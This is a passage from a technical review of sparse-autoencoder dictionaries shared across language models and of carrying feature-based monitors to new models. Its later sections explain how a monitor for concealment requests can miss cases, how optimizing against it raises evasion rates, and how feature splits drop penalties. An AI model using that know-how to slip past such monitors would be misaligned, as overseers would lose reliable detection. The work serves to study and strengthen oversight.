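$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_m E(x_m, \hat x_m) + \frac{\lambda}{N(N-1)} \sum_{m \neq m'} E(x_{m'}, \hat x_{m \to m'})$$

Here $N$ is the number of models, $\lambda$ is 1 and $E(x, \hat x) = \|x - \hat x\|^2 / \|x\|^2$. The formula omits a small extra term that revives dead features. To compute $\hat x_{m \to m'}$, the method takes model $m$'s strengths on the selected features, rescales them to the size typical of model $m'$ on that token, and passes them through the decoder of $m'$. In the example, A's strengths on features 2 and 3 are (400, 0), which become (4, 0) for B, whereas B's own are (3, 4). The resulting error pushes A's encoder to detect feature 3, whether or not reconstructing A's own activations requires it.

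Ognev and colleagues trained a dictionary of 32,768 features, with 128 active per token, on 3.9 million aligned positions of educational web text. The activations come from about 85% of the way through Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. The four models share one list of features, which saves work in describing them. Each model still has its own dictionary weights, so the total of 478 million parameters is the same as for four separate SAEs.

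### Reconstruction and agreement

The table gives the main results. The correlation column shows the median, across features, of each feature's typical correlation between its strengths in two models. Higher is better in every column.

| Dictionary | Explained variance, mean of four models | Explained variance, Gemma | Median correlation between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | 0.831 | 0.868 | 0.43 |
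| SharedSAE, each model selecting alone | 0.803 | 0.821 | 0.79 |
| SharedSAE, joint selection | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.90 |
| Universal SAE | 0.760 | 0.787 | 0.00 |
| SPARC, joint selection | 0.732 | 0.631 | 0.94 |
| SPARC, each model selecting alone | 0.613 | 0.251 | 0.00 |

When each model selects alone, SharedSAE explains 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs. The difference is more visible in the models' predictions. When Ognev and colleagues replaced a model's activations with their reconstruction, the divergence from its normal predictions averaged 0.33 for SharedSAE and 0.27 for separate SAEs. For Qwen3 alone, the figures were 0.31 and 0.19.

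The medians of zero for SPARC and the universal SAE make those designs look worse than they are, because rarely used features dominate the medians. (The correlations for both also come from shorter training runs than their reconstruction scores.) Among each system's 13,065 most-used features, the median number of a feature's top 50 activating tokens shared between two models was 33 for SharedSAE, 28 for the universal SAE, 19 for SPARC and 13 for matched separate SAEs. SharedSAE still leads, but its lead over the universal SAE is much smaller.

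SharedSAE's correlation of 0.785 is 1.8 times the 0.43 that nearest-neighbour matching achieved between separate SAEs. That baseline is low compared with the 0.68 that Wang and colleagues found for Pythia and Mamba, which shared a tokenizer and training data. Joint training would probably have a smaller advantage for models that share both.

The correlation exceeds the 0.77 that Ognev and colleagues got by matching two SAEs trained on the same model, Qwen3, from different seeds. Four different models can't be more alike than one model is to itself, so the difference must come from training the dictionaries together. As with a crosscoder, the agreement therefore doesn't measure how often separate models lead to the same features.

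On an average token, each model selects 128 features, and all four models share 59 of them, compared with about 3 expected by chance. Those 59 alone give an average explained variance of 0.725, compared with 0.803 for all 128. All four models regularly use 10,776 of the dictionary's features, meaning that each model selects each of them on at least 0.1% of tokens. About 19,000 features fall below that rate in every model.

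### Do descriptions carry over?

Ognev and colleagues sampled 100 features that fire at different rates. For each feature, a language model wrote one description based on the text that activated the feature most across the four models. An automatic evaluation then scored the description against each model's activations. One of the scores, *clarity*, measures how specific and unambiguous a description is, and Ognev and colleagues counted a score of 0.9 or more as clear.

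Across all combinations of feature and model, only 10.6% of descriptions were clear. The separate SAEs did no better, with 4.1% to 10.2%, so the low share seems to come from the automatic labelling, or from SAE features in general, rather than from sharing the dictionary.

About 17% of the features had a description that was clear in at least one model, and those descriptions had an average clarity of 0.85 across all four models. This average includes the models in which the description was already found to be clear, so it overstates how clear a description would be in a new model. The two percentages imply that a description that was clear in at least one model was clear in about two and a half of the four on average. Using the best of four descriptions, each written from one model's examples, 30% of features qualified and the average clarity was 0.89.

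A second test gave a much better result. Ognev and colleagues labelled each of 90 features four times, once from each model's own examples. For 88 features, all four labels described the same concept. However, they drew these features from a pool chosen partly because their strengths correlated well between models, so 88 of 90 is not an estimate for the whole dictionary. Most of the 90 concerned words, phrases or grammar, and 15 represented topics or styles of discourse.

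They also searched for features for 13 kinds of concept reported in earlier interpretability research, using eight pairs of contrasting texts for each. Most candidates failed, often because the feature responded to a related topic instead of the concept. The six features they present include one for positive judgments that responds in English and French, and one for cautious words such as "perhaps". An operator could use the same method to look for requests to hide information, since it starts from the concept and does not depend on automatic descriptions.

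### Do the features do the same things?

There is weaker evidence that changing a shared feature's strength changes the behaviour named in its description. The automatic evaluation measures this with a *faithfulness* score. Clear descriptions of shared features averaged 0.28, compared with 0.32 to 0.41 for separate SAEs, though the samples were too small to establish a difference. Features with high clarity scores in one model usually had high ones in the others (correlation 0.93), but this was much less true of faithfulness scores (0.37).

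Ognev and colleagues also gave each labelled feature two scores. The input score measures how well the feature reflects the text the model is reading, and the output score measures how well it influences the text the model produces. Between models, the input scores correlated at 0.52 and the output scores at 0.48, so a feature that steers one model well is only somewhat more likely than average to steer another well.

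A more direct test added each feature's direction to the activations and listed the 30 tokens whose scores rose most. The median overlap between two models' lists was 0.19, compared with zero for mismatched features. This figure understates the agreement because matched features can promote words for the same concept in different languages. A feature for rock layers promoted *sedimentary* in Gemma and equivalent Chinese words in Qwen3.

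In a steering test with 12 features, adding a feature at its normal high strength made its concept appear more often in all four models, by 16 to 22 percentage points on average. Random features of the same strength changed the rate by at most 4 points. Features for broad topics worked best, while detectors for particular tokens, such as the names of months, did not steer any model. These results are more relevant to steering a model than to using features as an alarm.

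### Attaching a model to a frozen dictionary

To add a model later, Ognev and colleagues freeze everything they have trained and give the new model a fresh encoder and decoder. The original models jointly select the active features at half of the training steps, and the new model selects them alone at the other half. Only the new weights change, so the existing descriptions still refer to the same features. Training took about an hour or less on one GPU.

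They first left out each of the four models in turn, trained on the other three and attached the fourth. They then attached three further models to the full dictionary:

| Attached model | Explained variance as a share of its own SAE's |
|---|---|
| Each of the four original models, left out in turn | 98% on average |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a chat version of one of the four | 101% |
| Hunyuan 1.8B, from another company | 101% |
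| Qwen3.5 2B, a hybrid that mostly uses linear attention | 97% |
| Qwen3.5 2B, without practice at selecting alone | 43% |

The last row shows how much training in feature selection alone matters. For the four original models, the reference SAEs used for the 98% figure were trained for only eight passes over the data, the same as the attached encoders. The left-out models reach about 95% when compared with the fully trained SAEs used for the 96.6% figure.

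The left-out models also agreed with the others as closely as if they had been included in training the dictionary, with a median correlation of 0.785 in both cases. The chat model is an easy case, because the dictionary's training included its base version. Hunyuan and the Qwen3.5 hybrid are better evidence that the method will work on an operator's next model.

### A common space first, then a dictionary

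Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, align the models before searching for features. They first train a pair of linear *adapters* for each model. Together with two small networks that all models share, these adapters translate the model's activations into a common space of 3,072 dimensions and back. The loss rewards accurate translation between models, pulls together points that represent the same text in different models, and pushes apart points for different texts. They then freeze this space and train a single TopK SAE on points from four models: Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, SmolLM2 1.7B and Falcon3 3B.

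Each input activates 32 of the SAE's 32,768 features. Kim and colleagues compared the active sets of two models on the same text by dividing the number of features in both sets by the number in either. The result was 0.59 to 0.61 for every pair, or about 24 shared features out of 32. OLMo 2 7B, which they attached afterwards, had the same overlap with the other four, although the SAE was not trained on its activations.

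OLMo's result depends partly on the four original models, because Kim and colleagues trained its adapter to put each text at the average of the points those models gave it. The SAE then received almost the same input from OLMo as from the others, and the same encoder will activate similar features on similar inputs. The overlap therefore mainly measures how well the adapters work. Individual features also agreed only moderately across models. For the 590 features they examined, the median overlap between the texts that activate a feature most in different models was 0.57.

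The common space also reduces accuracy more than SharedSAE does. Replacing activations with the shared SAE's reconstruction raised the prediction loss by 0.19 to 0.40, whereas each model's own SAE raised it by 0.06 to 0.13. Kim and colleagues describe this as keeping 94–99% of the separate SAEs' usefulness, but their zero point is a model with the activation removed entirely, and almost any reconstruction looks good compared with that.

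Kim and colleagues excluded five of their nine candidate models, including Gemma 3 4B and Mistral 7B, from the shared dictionary. Before training, they fitted a linear map between each candidate and Llama, and tested whether it could pick out the matching text among 4,096. The map succeeded less than 5% of the time for the excluded models and at least 98% of the time for the other four. Such a sharp split looks more like a technical obstacle, perhaps a few extreme activations, than a gradual difference in concepts. SharedSAE did include a smaller Gemma 3 model, at a later layer without such extreme activations. Still, an operator can't assume that the next model will fit an existing common space.

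### Does training force the agreement?

The strengths of SharedSAE's features may correlate between models because the models have the same concepts, or because the loss rewards the correlation. The measures differ in how directly training affects them:

| Measure | Role in training | SharedSAE's result |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing each model | In the loss | 96.6% of separate SAEs |
| Reconstructing one model from another | In the loss | Explained variance of 0.75 |
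| Selecting the same features | Imposed at every step | 59 of 128 when each selects alone |
| Correlated strengths | Rewarded through the loss | 0.785 |
| Transfer of descriptions | Not in the loss | Clarity of 0.85 |
| Similar geometry of decoder directions | Not in the loss | SVCCA of 0.34, against 0.17 for shuffled pairs |
| Similar effects on output | Not in the loss | Correlation of 0.48 between output scores |

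Ognev and colleagues accept that training optimizes two of their three criteria, shared selection and correlated strengths, but point out that it does not optimize the third, meaning. However, meaning is not a separate test here, because if a feature's strengths in two models correlate at 0.8, a description that predicts when it fires in one will usually predict when it fires in the other. The features' geometry and effects depend less on the training loss, and they show real but much weaker agreement between models.

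In an earlier, smaller version of the set-up, removing the second term of the loss lowered the median correlation from 0.87 to 0.70 and the overlap among the top 50 tokens from 20 to 10. This gives a rough idea of how much the term contributes. Not all of the remaining correlation is natural agreement, because the models still had to use the same selected features during training.

Ognev and colleagues tested SharedSAE on artificial data, where the true concepts are known, by giving three simulated models the same 512 concepts. SharedSAE recovered them as well as separate SAEs did with free matching, and recovery collapsed in a control where the models shared nothing. So the method loses nothing when the models have the same concepts. Real models probably share only some of their concepts, and the harder question is how SharedSAE handles the rest.

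Ognev and colleagues checked the encoders' raw responses for the most likely candidates and found only 24 SharedSAE features, 0.07% of the dictionary, that responded in a single model, 21 of them in Gemma. The four models may have nearly identical concepts, but the design also works against exclusive features, because a feature that only one model needs gets little support in the joint selection and worsens the reconstruction of the other models. A concept that only one model has could easily end up in the reconstruction error. SharedSAE is therefore a poor tool for finding differences between models, whereas crosscoders with dedicated features are designed for this.

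The agreement also held on Wikipedia text that the dictionary had not seen, with a median correlation of 0.72. This shows that the encoders learned more than the quirks of one text collection. Ognev and colleagues conclude that the sharing is a property of the models and not of the training text, but training had already aligned these encoders, so they would tend to agree on new text in either case.

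Held-out models are a stronger test because the features were fixed before the new model was added and could not have been adjusted to suit it. However, the new encoder learns from the original models' selections, which again rewards agreement. A simpler way of attaching Gemma, in the style of a method called Atlas-Alignment, gives the most informative figure. Ognev and colleagues fitted a linear map from Gemma's activations to Qwen3's and applied Qwen3's existing encoder, without any training on features. The median correlation with the other original models was still 0.72, compared with 0.785 for the full method, although the reconstruction was much worse.

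Most of the agreement on when features fire therefore doesn't depend on training the new model to agree feature by feature. A linear map can read these features from a model that wasn't used to define them, which is what an alarm needs. The new model's own SAE may not contain the same features, though, and the model may not use the information, since a linear map can also pick up a property that the later layers ignore. Attaching a model with random weights would show how much of the agreement comes from the text alone.

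### Size, language, depth and rare concepts

SharedSAE's evidence comes from English text and models of one to two billion parameters, mostly at one depth. An earlier run on middle layers gave similar results: under joint selection, the shared dictionary explained 92–95% as much variance as the separate SAEs. Kim and colleagues attached models of up to 14.8 billion parameters to their common space, and matching texts still landed close together. But the space preserved only 59% of the variance in Qwen3 14B's activations, compared with 98% for the smallest Llama. Kim and colleagues suggest that wide activations lose information when reduced to 3,072 dimensions, though the models also differ in other ways.

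Rare concepts are a bigger concern for the operator. If requests to hide information appear on two tokens in a million, SharedSAE's 3.9 million training positions contain about eight of them, and educational web pages probably contain fewer. The dictionary may therefore have no feature for the concept in any of its models. Adding training data that includes such requests could fix this, but only before the dictionary is frozen.

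Freezing keeps the descriptions valid, but it also prevents the dictionary from gaining features. If a new model has learned a concept that none of the original models had, the attached encoder can only express it through existing features or leave it out. A small drop in explained variance wouldn't reveal the omission, so the operator would still need to train a separate SAE on the new model from time to time and look for features the shared dictionary can't account for.

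## Whether matched features have the same effects

Two features that always fire together can still have different effects on their models' outputs. Suppose the old and new models each have a feature for requests to hide information, but later layers use it only in the old model. An alarm triggered by the feature would work on both models, but removing the feature would change only the old model's answers. Activation correlations can't reveal this difference, so researchers change a feature in each model and compare the outcomes. Some evidence suggests that matched features agree less in their effects than in when they fire. SharedSAE's features had only moderately similar effects across models, which Ognev and colleagues interpret as partial alignment.

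The most thorough ablation test compares dictionaries of a single image model. Tests across language models mostly transfer a direction from one model to another, which doesn't show whether two separately trained dictionaries contain features with the same effects.

### Ablating a feature and its match

Li's *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* is about vision encoders, networks that turn an image into one vector per patch. Li trained five SAEs from different seeds in each of three settings and sampled 128 features from each SAE. Li then used the Hungarian algorithm to match every sampled feature with a partner in each of the other four SAEs, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting. For each pair, Li removed the feature's contribution, ran the encoder's later layers and recorded how the output changed, then did the same for the partner.

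If $\delta$ is the change from removing the feature and $\delta'$ the change from removing its match, the error is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2}$$

where the sums run over 500 images that the SAEs were not trained on. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, a bound Li chose before the main tests.

For example, suppose the output is just two numbers, and removing a feature changes them by (4, 0). The denominator is then 16.

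| Change from removing the match | Error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2/16 = 0.125 | Pass |
| (2, 0) | 4/16 = 0.25 | Just passes |
| (4, 3) | 9/16 = 0.56 | Fail |
| (8, 0) | 16/16 = 1 | Fail |

The third match reproduces the whole original change but also adds another. The fourth produces a change in the right direction but twice the size, so its error is as large as that of a match with no effect. This error measure is stricter than the causal similarity defined earlier, which ignores differences in size.

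The results varied widely between settings:

| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features per dictionary | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| Average active features per token | 552 | 223 | 76 |
| Pairs with decoder and encoder cosines above 0.7 | 512 | 1,338 | 2,016 |
| Pairs that pass | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |
| Features whose matches pass in all four other SAEs | 8% | 33% | 58% |

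Dictionary size had a large effect on the pass rate. In an earlier run on layer 11 of DINOv2 with 6,144 features, 41% of pairs passed, compared with 70% for the half-size dictionaries. Doubling the bound to 0.5 raised the pass rate in the first setting from 12% to only 16%, so a strict bound does not explain the low rate.

Pairs very rarely pass by chance. None of the 3,200 pairs passed in any setting when the second SAE had random decoder directions. Li also kept the trained SAEs but swapped the matches among the features, and none of those 4,608 pairs passed either. But these controls are easy to beat, because a random partner is usually unrelated to the original feature. Giving each feature its second-best match would be a harder test of whether the matching had found the right partner or only a related one.

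### Predicting the effect without running the model

The familiar 0.7 threshold turned out to be necessary but not sufficient. No pair with either cosine at or below 0.7 passed in the three settings, but at layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs above it failed too. The reason is clearer from the error at the edited layer, before later layers have acted. There it equals

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the activation similarity without centring, and $r$ is the match's overall firing strength divided by the feature's. Whatever the value of $r$, this error can't fall below $1 - (c\rho)^2$. Two features with a decoder cosine of 0.7 therefore have an error of at least 0.51, even if they fire on exactly the same patches in the same proportions. Such a pair can pass only if later layers discard much of the difference.

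Li tested two ways to predict which pairs would pass. The *cosine rule* requires a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 and an encoder cosine of at least 0.71. It was wrong for 57 to 86 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, mostly because it rejected pairs that passed. The *layer rule* requires the error at the edited layer to be at most 0.25, and it was wrong for 23 to 34. Li added the layer rule after seeing the main results, but it also did better than the cosine rule on new images and newly sampled features.

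A pair of features needs more than matching decoder directions to pass. Li shuffled the encoders among the features in copies of the SAEs, so that every pair had a decoder cosine of 1 but its two features fired on different patches, and none of the 640 pairs passed.

The layer rule is also much faster than the full test. At layer 6 of DINOv2, it took 0.010 seconds per pair, excluding the shared computation needed to reach that layer, compared with 1.081 seconds for the full test. But the layer rule can miss differences that later layers amplify. One pair had an error of 0.178 at the edited layer and 0.451 at the output, and the disagreement persisted on a third set of images. Li therefore recommends screening pairs with the layer rule and saving the full test for edits whose final effect matters.

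Splitting explains few of the failures. If a feature were split into several features in the other SAE, removing a suitable combination of them should reproduce the original effect. Li tried adding up to eight features one at a time, which raised the number of passing pairs by at most five in any setting. A weighted combination of all the features raised it by 41 to 62, or about two percentage points. Among pairs that failed the 0.7 threshold, at most 11 per setting passed with the weighted combination. Dictionaries of different sizes probably contain more splits, so transport plans could still help there. For equal-sized dictionaries, many features seem to have no counterpart, even among fixed combinations of features.

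### Scoring matching methods by substitution

A benchmark for matching methods could replace features with their matches and measure how much the model's predictions worsen. Cao and colleagues did this for matches between layers of one language model, but the methods scored almost the same. Between layers 12 and 13 of Gemma 2 2B, their method produced nearly three times as many acceptable matches as decoder cosine. Yet the prediction loss after substitution was 2.74784 for their method and 2.74774 for decoder cosine, which did very slightly better.

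One likely reason is that a bad match for a rare feature hardly changes a loss averaged over all text. Li's error measure divides by the effect of the feature being tested, so matches for rare and common features have to meet the same standard.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) uses ablation to test dictionary features matched to known features by decoder cosine. The cosine correlated at 0.657 with the logarithm of how specifically ablation affected the right feature, so better matches tended to have more specific effects. But in a deliberately degraded dictionary, 17 of 22 matched features never fired when the known feature appeared alone, and ablating them had no effect. At least some of these would still have counted as successes in a benchmark based only on directions.

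### Moving features with a fitted map

Chen and colleagues approached the problem differently, by taking features from one language model and inserting them into another. They worked with pairs of different-sized models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families. The training loss for the two affine maps described earlier, $T_\uparrow$ from the smaller model's activations $h_A$ to the larger model's $h_B$ and $T_\downarrow$ back, is

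$$\|T_\uparrow(h_A) - h_B\|^2 + \|T_\downarrow(h_B) - h_A\|^2 + \alpha\,\big(\|T_\downarrow T_\uparrow(h_A) - h_A\|^2 + \|T_\uparrow T_\downarrow(h_B) - h_B\|^2\big)$$

The terms multiplied by $\alpha$ push the maps to undo each other. Moving a single feature requires both maps' matrices, $P_\uparrow$ and $P_\downarrow$. A direction $v$ that the smaller model adds to its activations becomes $P_\uparrow v$ in the larger one. A detector $w$ becomes $P_\downarrow^\top w$, because $P_\downarrow$ must first map the larger model's activation back into the smaller model's space, where $w$ applies.

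Detectors and steering directions need different rules for translation between models, and the two rules can give different vectors. Suppose model B represents everything as model A does, except that its first number is twice as large. A detector that adds the two numbers in A, with weights (1, 1), needs weights (0.5, 1) in B. A steering direction of (1, 1) in A becomes (2, 1) in B. The two translated vectors have a cosine of only 0.8, although the originals were identical. The rules would agree if the map from A to B were a pure rotation.

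To test the maps, Chen and colleagues ran the first part of one model, translated its activations and ran the rest of the other model on the result. GPT-2 small feeding GPT-2 medium gave a prediction loss of 3.08, about the same as GPT-2 small alone (3.07). Gemma 2 2B feeding the 9B model gave 3.28, much worse than either model alone (2.52 and 2.36). Chen and colleagues consider these results good enough to support a weak form of universality, but the Gemma map clearly loses a lot of information that the larger model needs.

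*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that the stitching test can underrate a map trained to reproduce activations, like Chen and colleagues', because the training doesn't prioritize what later layers use. The test can also overrate a map trained only to get the right output, since that map may rely on quirks of the receiving model.

Transferring a whole dictionary saved computation but didn't replace training. The transferred Gemma dictionaries left 21–42% of the variance unexplained. When used as a starting point for further training on Pythia-160m, a transferred dictionary reached about 90% explained variance with 30–50% less computation than a randomly initialized one. That figure includes the computation for the map but not for collecting the activations, and for small dictionaries the map required more computation than it saved. The transferred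 features also moved less during training than randomly initialized ones, which could help an operator keep track of them. However, the resulting similarity is not independent evidence of a match, because the dictionaries share a starting point.

### Which features survive the move

On eight classification tasks, detectors trained on Pythia-70m activations and transferred to Pythia-160m were about as accurate as detectors trained directly on Pythia-160m activations.

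Steering was less consistent. Chen and colleagues took directions that make a model answer in another language and transferred them between Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The transferred directions worked on average, but for many languages they worked either nearly as well as the receiving model's own directions or hardly at all. Directions for more common languages tended to transfer better. Directions for following general formatting instructions did worse than those for languages.

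To see which dictionary features transferred, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences to change the topic but keep the structure. They called a feature *structural* if it fired on every version and *semantic* if it fired on only some. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" could become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". A feature for the last comma in a list would fire on both, while a feature for food would fire only on the first.

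They then estimated each feature's direct contribution to the next token's score, before and after the move, and correlated the two. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer very well or very badly. Frequency may partly explain this, because a feature that fires often is more likely to fire somewhere in every version, whatever it represents. The transfer measure is also a correlation, and it ignores effects that pass through later layers. The operator's feature for requests to hide information would be semantic, so it is hard to predict from these results whether it would transfer.

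Chen and colleagues examined a few features more closely. One feature in GPT-2 small reduced the influence of a later attention head by making the head attend to the start of the text. When they transferred the feature to GPT-2 medium, it still did this to one head, but it also had the opposite effect in that model, which they could not explain.

### Larger and unrelated language models

Chen and colleagues only compared models within a family. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, covered 110 ordered pairs of chat models from five families, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. They didn't use dictionary features. Their directions are differences between a model's average activations on two sets of examples, such as prompts that it should refuse and prompts that it should answer. They measured *recovery*, the share of the receiving model's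 own effect that the transferred direction reproduces:

$$R = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{native}} - E_0}$$

Here $E_0$ is the result without the direction. If the receiving model's own direction raises some behaviour from 0% to 80% of answers and the transferred one raises it to 60%, recovery is 75%.

| Direction | Map fitted on ordinary questions | With unlabelled task examples added |
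|---|---|---|
| Refusing a request | 54% | 102% |
| Recognizing correct answers, ARC science questions | 16% | 88% |
| Recognizing correct answers, TruthfulQA | 77% | 98% |

Random directions recovered at most 1% of the refusal effect. This control matters because, according to Armstrong and colleagues, Syed (2026) found that a transferred direction for misaligned behaviour changed other models' answers only about as much as random directions did.

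High recovery in the second column is partly a result of how the map was fitted. The added examples include both kinds of prompt, so a map that fits them well will turn one model's difference of averages into something close to the other's. The first column, where the map was fitted without these examples, is better evidence of structure that the models share, and its values vary considerably.

The improvement is still useful in practice. The ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, but these came without answers, and the direction for correct answers depends on how a model represents a question followed by an answer. A linear map is reliable only for the kinds of variation in its training data. For refusal, 16 examples of each kind were enough. An operator who fits a map on ordinary web text should therefore add requests to hide information, even if they are unlabelled.

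Detecting a concept seems to transfer between models better than steering it. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) moved directions for truthfulness and sentiment between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, using the appropriate transfer rule for detection and for steering. Detectors kept 81–91% of their above-chance accuracy, while steering directions kept 44–93% of their effect. The detector kept the larger share in 11 of 12 cases. Part of the gap comes from the accuracy scale, which compresses differences near its maximum. On a scale without that ceiling, detectors kept 65–79% and were ahead in 9 of the 12 cases. Even within a single model, the best detector was not the best steering direction. For truthfulness, steering with it had 21–64% of the effect of steering with the simple difference of averages, at the same level of disruption to unrelated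 text. A matched feature that works very well for detection may therefore work poorly for steering.

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, also compared side effects. For example, pushing a model towards *dog* should also make *puppy* more likely. For each word, they computed the direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce it, averaged over many texts. For each of 56 ordered pairs of models from different families, they fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. The transferred direction's effects on 2,499 other words correlated with those of the receiving model's own direction at 0.78 at middle depth and 0.72 in late layers. The best linear map reached 0.85 and 0.78 at the same depths.

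This supports McCann's prediction that a rotation would transfer steering directions between models, at least for these words. But the match is between two directions in the receiving model. When Murphy and Brostow compared the side effects of each model's own direction for the same word, the correlation was only about 0.45. Two models can each have a good direction for *dog* and still differ considerably in what else it changes. The directions are also defined by their effect on the output, which makes them easier to transfer than features chosen for what they detect.

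Other studies suggest that success depends on the models involved. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that translated activations matched the right counterpart in 45–50% of cases for three pairs of models, but that inserting them during text generation worked only for some architectures. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) compares seven ways of mapping activations. Its own method was best between Llama models of different sizes but did worse than several others when moving a direction from Llama to Qwen. By contrast, *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) concludes that a simple rotation can carry a labelled set of features to several model families, for both finding concepts and steering.

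### Ablating counterparts in two language models

*Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) comes closer to testing separate dictionary features in two language models, examining one in Gemma 2 and one in Gemma 3 that seem to help start a translation. Strengthening the Gemma 2 feature improved translation quality in every language setting tested, by 1.00 to 7.46 points on COMET, a standard score, and removing it lowered quality in all of them. The Gemma 3 feature followed the same pattern in all but one setting, though strengthening it produced smaller gains. The two features therefore have similar roles, but one pair from models built by the same company is too little evidence to tell how often matched features share an effect.

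None of these studies ablates a large sample of matched features in independently trained language models. Li's error can't be applied directly, because the two models' outputs may use different vocabularies. Researchers could instead compare changes in the scores of words that are single tokens in both vocabularies, as Murphy and Brostow did. They would also need to run the same test on two dictionaries of each model as a baseline. The test text would have to include the concept in question, and ordinary web pages contain hardly any requests to hide information.

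## Carrying a concept-level specification to another model

The operator's alarm is a simple *concept-level specification*, meaning a rule, monitor or goal stated in terms of concepts read from a model's internal features. *Re-anchoring* means attaching such a specification to the features of a different model. A version of this problem appeared in AI theory years before anyone trained SAEs on language models. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) asked what happens to an agent's goal when the agent replaces the world model in which its programmers defined that goal.

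Suppose an agent that models the world with classical physics has to keep a room at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects. Its goal now refers to things that its new world model may not contain, and it can't plan until it has a translation of the goal into the new model's terms. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*, where an agent's *ontology* is its model of what exists.

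### A probabilistic map between two world models

De Blanc works with world models that have a finite number of hidden states. Each action changes the state with certain probabilities, and each state produces certain observations. The goal is a utility function $U$, which gives every state $r$ of the old model a value. To value a state $s$ of the new model, the method averages over the old states it might correspond to:

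$$U'(s) = \sum_r \varphi(r \mid s)\, U(r)$$

The map $\varphi$ gives the probability that new state $s$ corresponds to old state $r$. To find it, de Blanc also introduces a map $\psi$ in the other direction and asks that each model be able to simulate the other. If $T_0^x$ and $T_1^x$ hold the old and new models' transition probabilities for action $x$, then

$$\psi\, T_0^x\, \varphi \approx T_1^x$$

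Translating a state from the new model into the old one, predicting the result of the action there and translating that result back should give nearly the same answer as the new model. The same must hold in reverse, and the two models should predict the same observations. A computer search then looks for the pair of maps with the smallest total mismatch, without using the names of the states.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes its corridor has four positions and wants to stand at the right end. The corridor actually has five. The best map from ten searches matched each end with the same end and the fourth position with the old third. It mapped the new middle position to the old second or third, each with a probability of about one half. The right end keeps its value of 1 and every other position gets 0, which is the desired result.

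This goal is easy to translate because the right end has an obvious counterpart. If the programmers had instead given a value of 1 to both positions in the left half of the corridor, the same map would give the new middle position a value of 0.503. The programmers never had to decide whether a middle position belongs to the left half. The map assigns it a value by averaging, and neither world model shows whether the programmers would have wanted that.

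De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and leaves open what to do when the agent's sensors change. The search also found several local optima, so the translation of a goal can depend on where the search starts.

Transport plans between dictionaries are similar maps. Dividing a column of the plan by its total gives the fraction of a new feature that belongs to each old one. We can then use these fractions to transfer a rule's weights to the new features, just as $\varphi$ is used to transfer $U$. But de Blanc's maps must also preserve the consequences of actions, while a plan based on activations matches features only by when they fire.

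### What re-anchoring needs

A re-anchored rule keeps its meaning under five conditions, which researchers have tested to very different degrees:

| Condition | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| The feature has a counterpart | The most common measurement, both within and between models |
| The counterpart is unique, or all its parts are known | Transport plans address this, but only between dictionaries of one model |
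| It fires correctly on unusual inputs | Matching studies mostly use ordinary text; studies of SAE-based detectors test this within one model |
| It has the same effect | 12–70% of pairs passed Li's ablation test on image models; most tests between language models move a direction instead |
| It still works when a system is optimized against it | None from the matching studies |

Only a rule that steers the model requires the feature to have the same effect in both models. The last condition matters when a company uses the feature as a training penalty or users look for wordings that avoid the alarm.

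Optimization can turn a small error rate into a large one. Suppose a feature is used to penalize answers that conceal something, but it fails to fire on 5% of them. A system that writes one such answer avoids the penalty 5% of the time. If it writes 20 and keeps the one with the lowest penalty, it avoids the penalty $1 - 0.95^{20} = 64\%$ of the time, assuming the misses are independent. Training could do more damage, because it can also change the activations used to compute the feature. High correlations on ordinary text provide little evidence about either risk.

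### A penalty carried through a split and a merge

Suppose the old model has a feature for answers that help someone conceal information, and the operator takes 10 points off a draft answer's score for each unit of the feature's strength. In the new model's dictionary, the feature has split into two, one for concealing money and one for concealing product faults.

| Draft answer | Old feature | New: money | New: faults | Old penalty | Penalty on money feature only | Penalty on both |
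|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps hide income from the tax office | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Helps hide a brake fault from a buyer | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

If the operator moves the penalty to the money feature alone, the answer about the brakes is not penalized. Adding the two strengths restores the old rule exactly.

In a real split, the new features may fire at different strengths from the old one. If the faults feature fires twice as strongly as the old one did on the same text, its weight should be 5 instead of 10. The parts can also overlap. An answer about hiding the cost of a fault might activate both parts at 0.6 where the old feature also reached 0.6, and adding them would give a penalty of 12 instead of 6. Using only the larger activation would fix that case. The operator can choose among such formulas by running both models on the same answers and comparing the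 penalties, but every formula will omit any part that the operator hasn't found.

A merge is worse. Suppose the old dictionary has separate features for concealment and for protecting privacy, and the operator penalizes only concealment. If the new dictionary has a single feature for withholding information, transferring the penalty to that feature would also penalize protecting privacy.

| Draft answer | Old: concealment | Old: privacy | New: withholding | Intended penalty |
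|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hides losses from an auditor | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
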